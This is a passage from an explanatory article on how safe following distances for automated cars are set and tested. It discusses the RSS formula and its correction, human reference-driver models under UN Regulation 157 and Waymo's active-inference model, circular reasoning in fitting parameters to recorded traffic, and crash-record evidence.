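Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The last distance is what the formula gives if the front car stops instantly.

Nobody would accept 700 metres as an everyday rule. Koopman and his co-authors instead propose dividing driving conditions into small classes, such as flat dry road or possible ice patches, and calculating a separate distance for each. The proof then holds within each class, and the uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one. Replays of recorded driving rarely separate conditions this way.

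The three researchers also corrected the formula for followers with better brakes than the car ahead, the case that Hasuo's condition on the braking rates excludes. Koopman and colleagues add a second distance for cases in which such a follower is still the faster car when the response time ends:

$$(v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b_{\max})\rho^2 + \frac{\big(v_r - v_f + (a + b_{\max})\rho\big)^2}{2\,(b_{\min} - b_{\max})}$$

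The first two terms give the ground the follower gains during the response time, and the last gives what he gains afterwards until the speeds match. The larger of the two distances applies. With the mildest parameter set that Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried, the original formula requires no gap at 100 km/h, while the corrected one requires 3 metres. The correction fixes the proof, but the parameters remain the problem, because a driver 3 metres behind another car at that speed is hardly safe in any ordinary sense.

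### Who counts as a competent driver?

People who call the rule too strict usually mean that competent drivers break it. But traffic recordings include good, bad, tired and distracted drivers, and the data doesn't identify the competent ones. Nor does the lack of a crash show that a driver is competent. If an average driver has one fatal accident per million hours, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, a driver ten times as dangerous has only a 1 in 26 million chance of having one during a typical 13.6-second highD clip.

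Even good drivers don't always drive as well as they can. Olleja describes much of what they do as "satisficing", or settling for what seems good enough. Researchers can define a reference driver by a cautious percentile of the recorded behaviour, such as the 80th, but this standard becomes very demanding when it applies to several measures at once. If a driver had to be among the most cautious 20 per cent on three independent measures, fewer than 1 in 100 people would qualify.

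UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help determine which crashes a person could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both on 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which another car cut in. They removed the human driver's evasive braking and kept the car at constant speed until the model triggered braking.

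The Competent and Careful Driver Model detects a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes hard if the time to collision is below two seconds. It braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, and it crashed in three. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

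Olleja and colleagues conclude that one model is not competent enough and the other is too careful. The comparison favored the human drivers, though, because every event was a near-crash that the driver had managed to avoid, and the sample excluded drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event. A model could therefore match the humans' record of avoiding crashes but not beat it. In 14 of the 38 events, the cars would have missed each other even if nobody had braked, so only 24 events tested crash avoidance.

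Mattas and colleagues (2022) had earlier run the two models on everyday motorway driving from highD. According to Olleja and colleagues, the Fuzzy Safety Model often braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. This is evidence against the model as a description of human driving, but it doesn't apply directly to RSS, which has its own lateral test.

A newer reference driver comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) builds on active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience. As Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* explains, the theory assumes that people always try to minimise surprise. The simulated driver keeps updating its beliefs about what others will do and chooses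 its actions accordingly. According to the 2025 preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, the driver perceives danger through looming, the growth of another vehicle's image as the vehicle gets closer, and reacts once enough evidence of danger has built up. Unlike the Competent and Careful Driver Model, it has no fixed waiting time.

The researchers compared the model with people in three emergencies: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car entering the lane and a car failing to yield (IO+, *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human*, 2026). Arkady Zgonnikov, one of the researchers, told IO+ that the model braked after realistic reaction times and chose between braking and steering much as people did. Waymo (2026) uses the model as a "careful, competent" benchmark for its own cars.

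However, a model that behaves like the people in a test is not necessarily competent. The researchers designed the model to reproduce human behaviour, including how likely people are to crash, so its competence depends on whom they compared it with and how Waymo set it up. Waymo also helped build the standard it uses to judge its cars.

A more important limit for the dispute about following distances is that all three models describe how a driver responds to an emergency, while the RSS distance concerns how much room he left beforehand. A driver can brake very well in an emergency and still routinely follow 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead, so matching his reactions would not show that his gap was long enough.

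### The circle, and how to break it

Fitting the RSS parameters to recorded gaps until, say, 95 per cent of drivers comply cannot show that those drivers are safe, because researchers chose the 95 per cent as their target. Without an independent definition of competence, this method treats whatever most people do as the standard.

If every driver halved their following distance, refitting the rule to new recordings would shorten the safe distance, and 95 per cent of drivers would again comply. The violation rate would stay the same even though the roads had become more dangerous.

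The opposite conclusion can also rest on a circular argument. If someone takes the rule's parameters from a textbook, finds that 60 per cent of drivers break the rule and concludes that those drivers are dangerous, they have assumed that the textbook distance is the right one. Olleja writes that RSS tends to be very cautious even compared with careful and competent drivers. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the extra distance is unnecessary unless those drivers' gaps are known to be safe.

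Turning recorded traffic into simulated crashes is not enough either. Olleja tried this with highD by replacing the following driver with one who never reacted. The resulting crashes were much milder than real ones, with smaller speed differences and gentler braking by the car ahead. An automatic braking system also avoided a much larger share of them than of real crashes. A parameter set that looked safe in these simulated crashes could still fail in real ones.

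Crash records can test the rule without circular reasoning because they don't depend on the RSS formula. The most useful study would measure drivers' usual following distances and count how often each driver hits the car ahead per mile driven, on similar roads and in similar traffic. If drivers who usually follow one second behind crashed no more often than those who follow two seconds behind, the longer distance would be hard to justify. If they crashed several times as often, the high violation rates would indicate a real danger. The study would also have to record where drivers look, since those who follow closely may differ in attention too. The UDV comparison of black spots and control points comes close, but it compares places rather than drivers.

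*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often per mile, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure weakens the objection that cautious cars cause rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly.

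Neither figure isolates the effect of following distance, because driverless cars also differ from human drivers in other ways, such as never looking at a phone. An operator could measure that effect by having part of its fleet keep a longer gap and changing nothing else. Rear-end crashes are rare, so the test would need a very large number of miles, but rates of hard braking and cut-ins would give an early indication of the longer gap's benefits and drawbacks.
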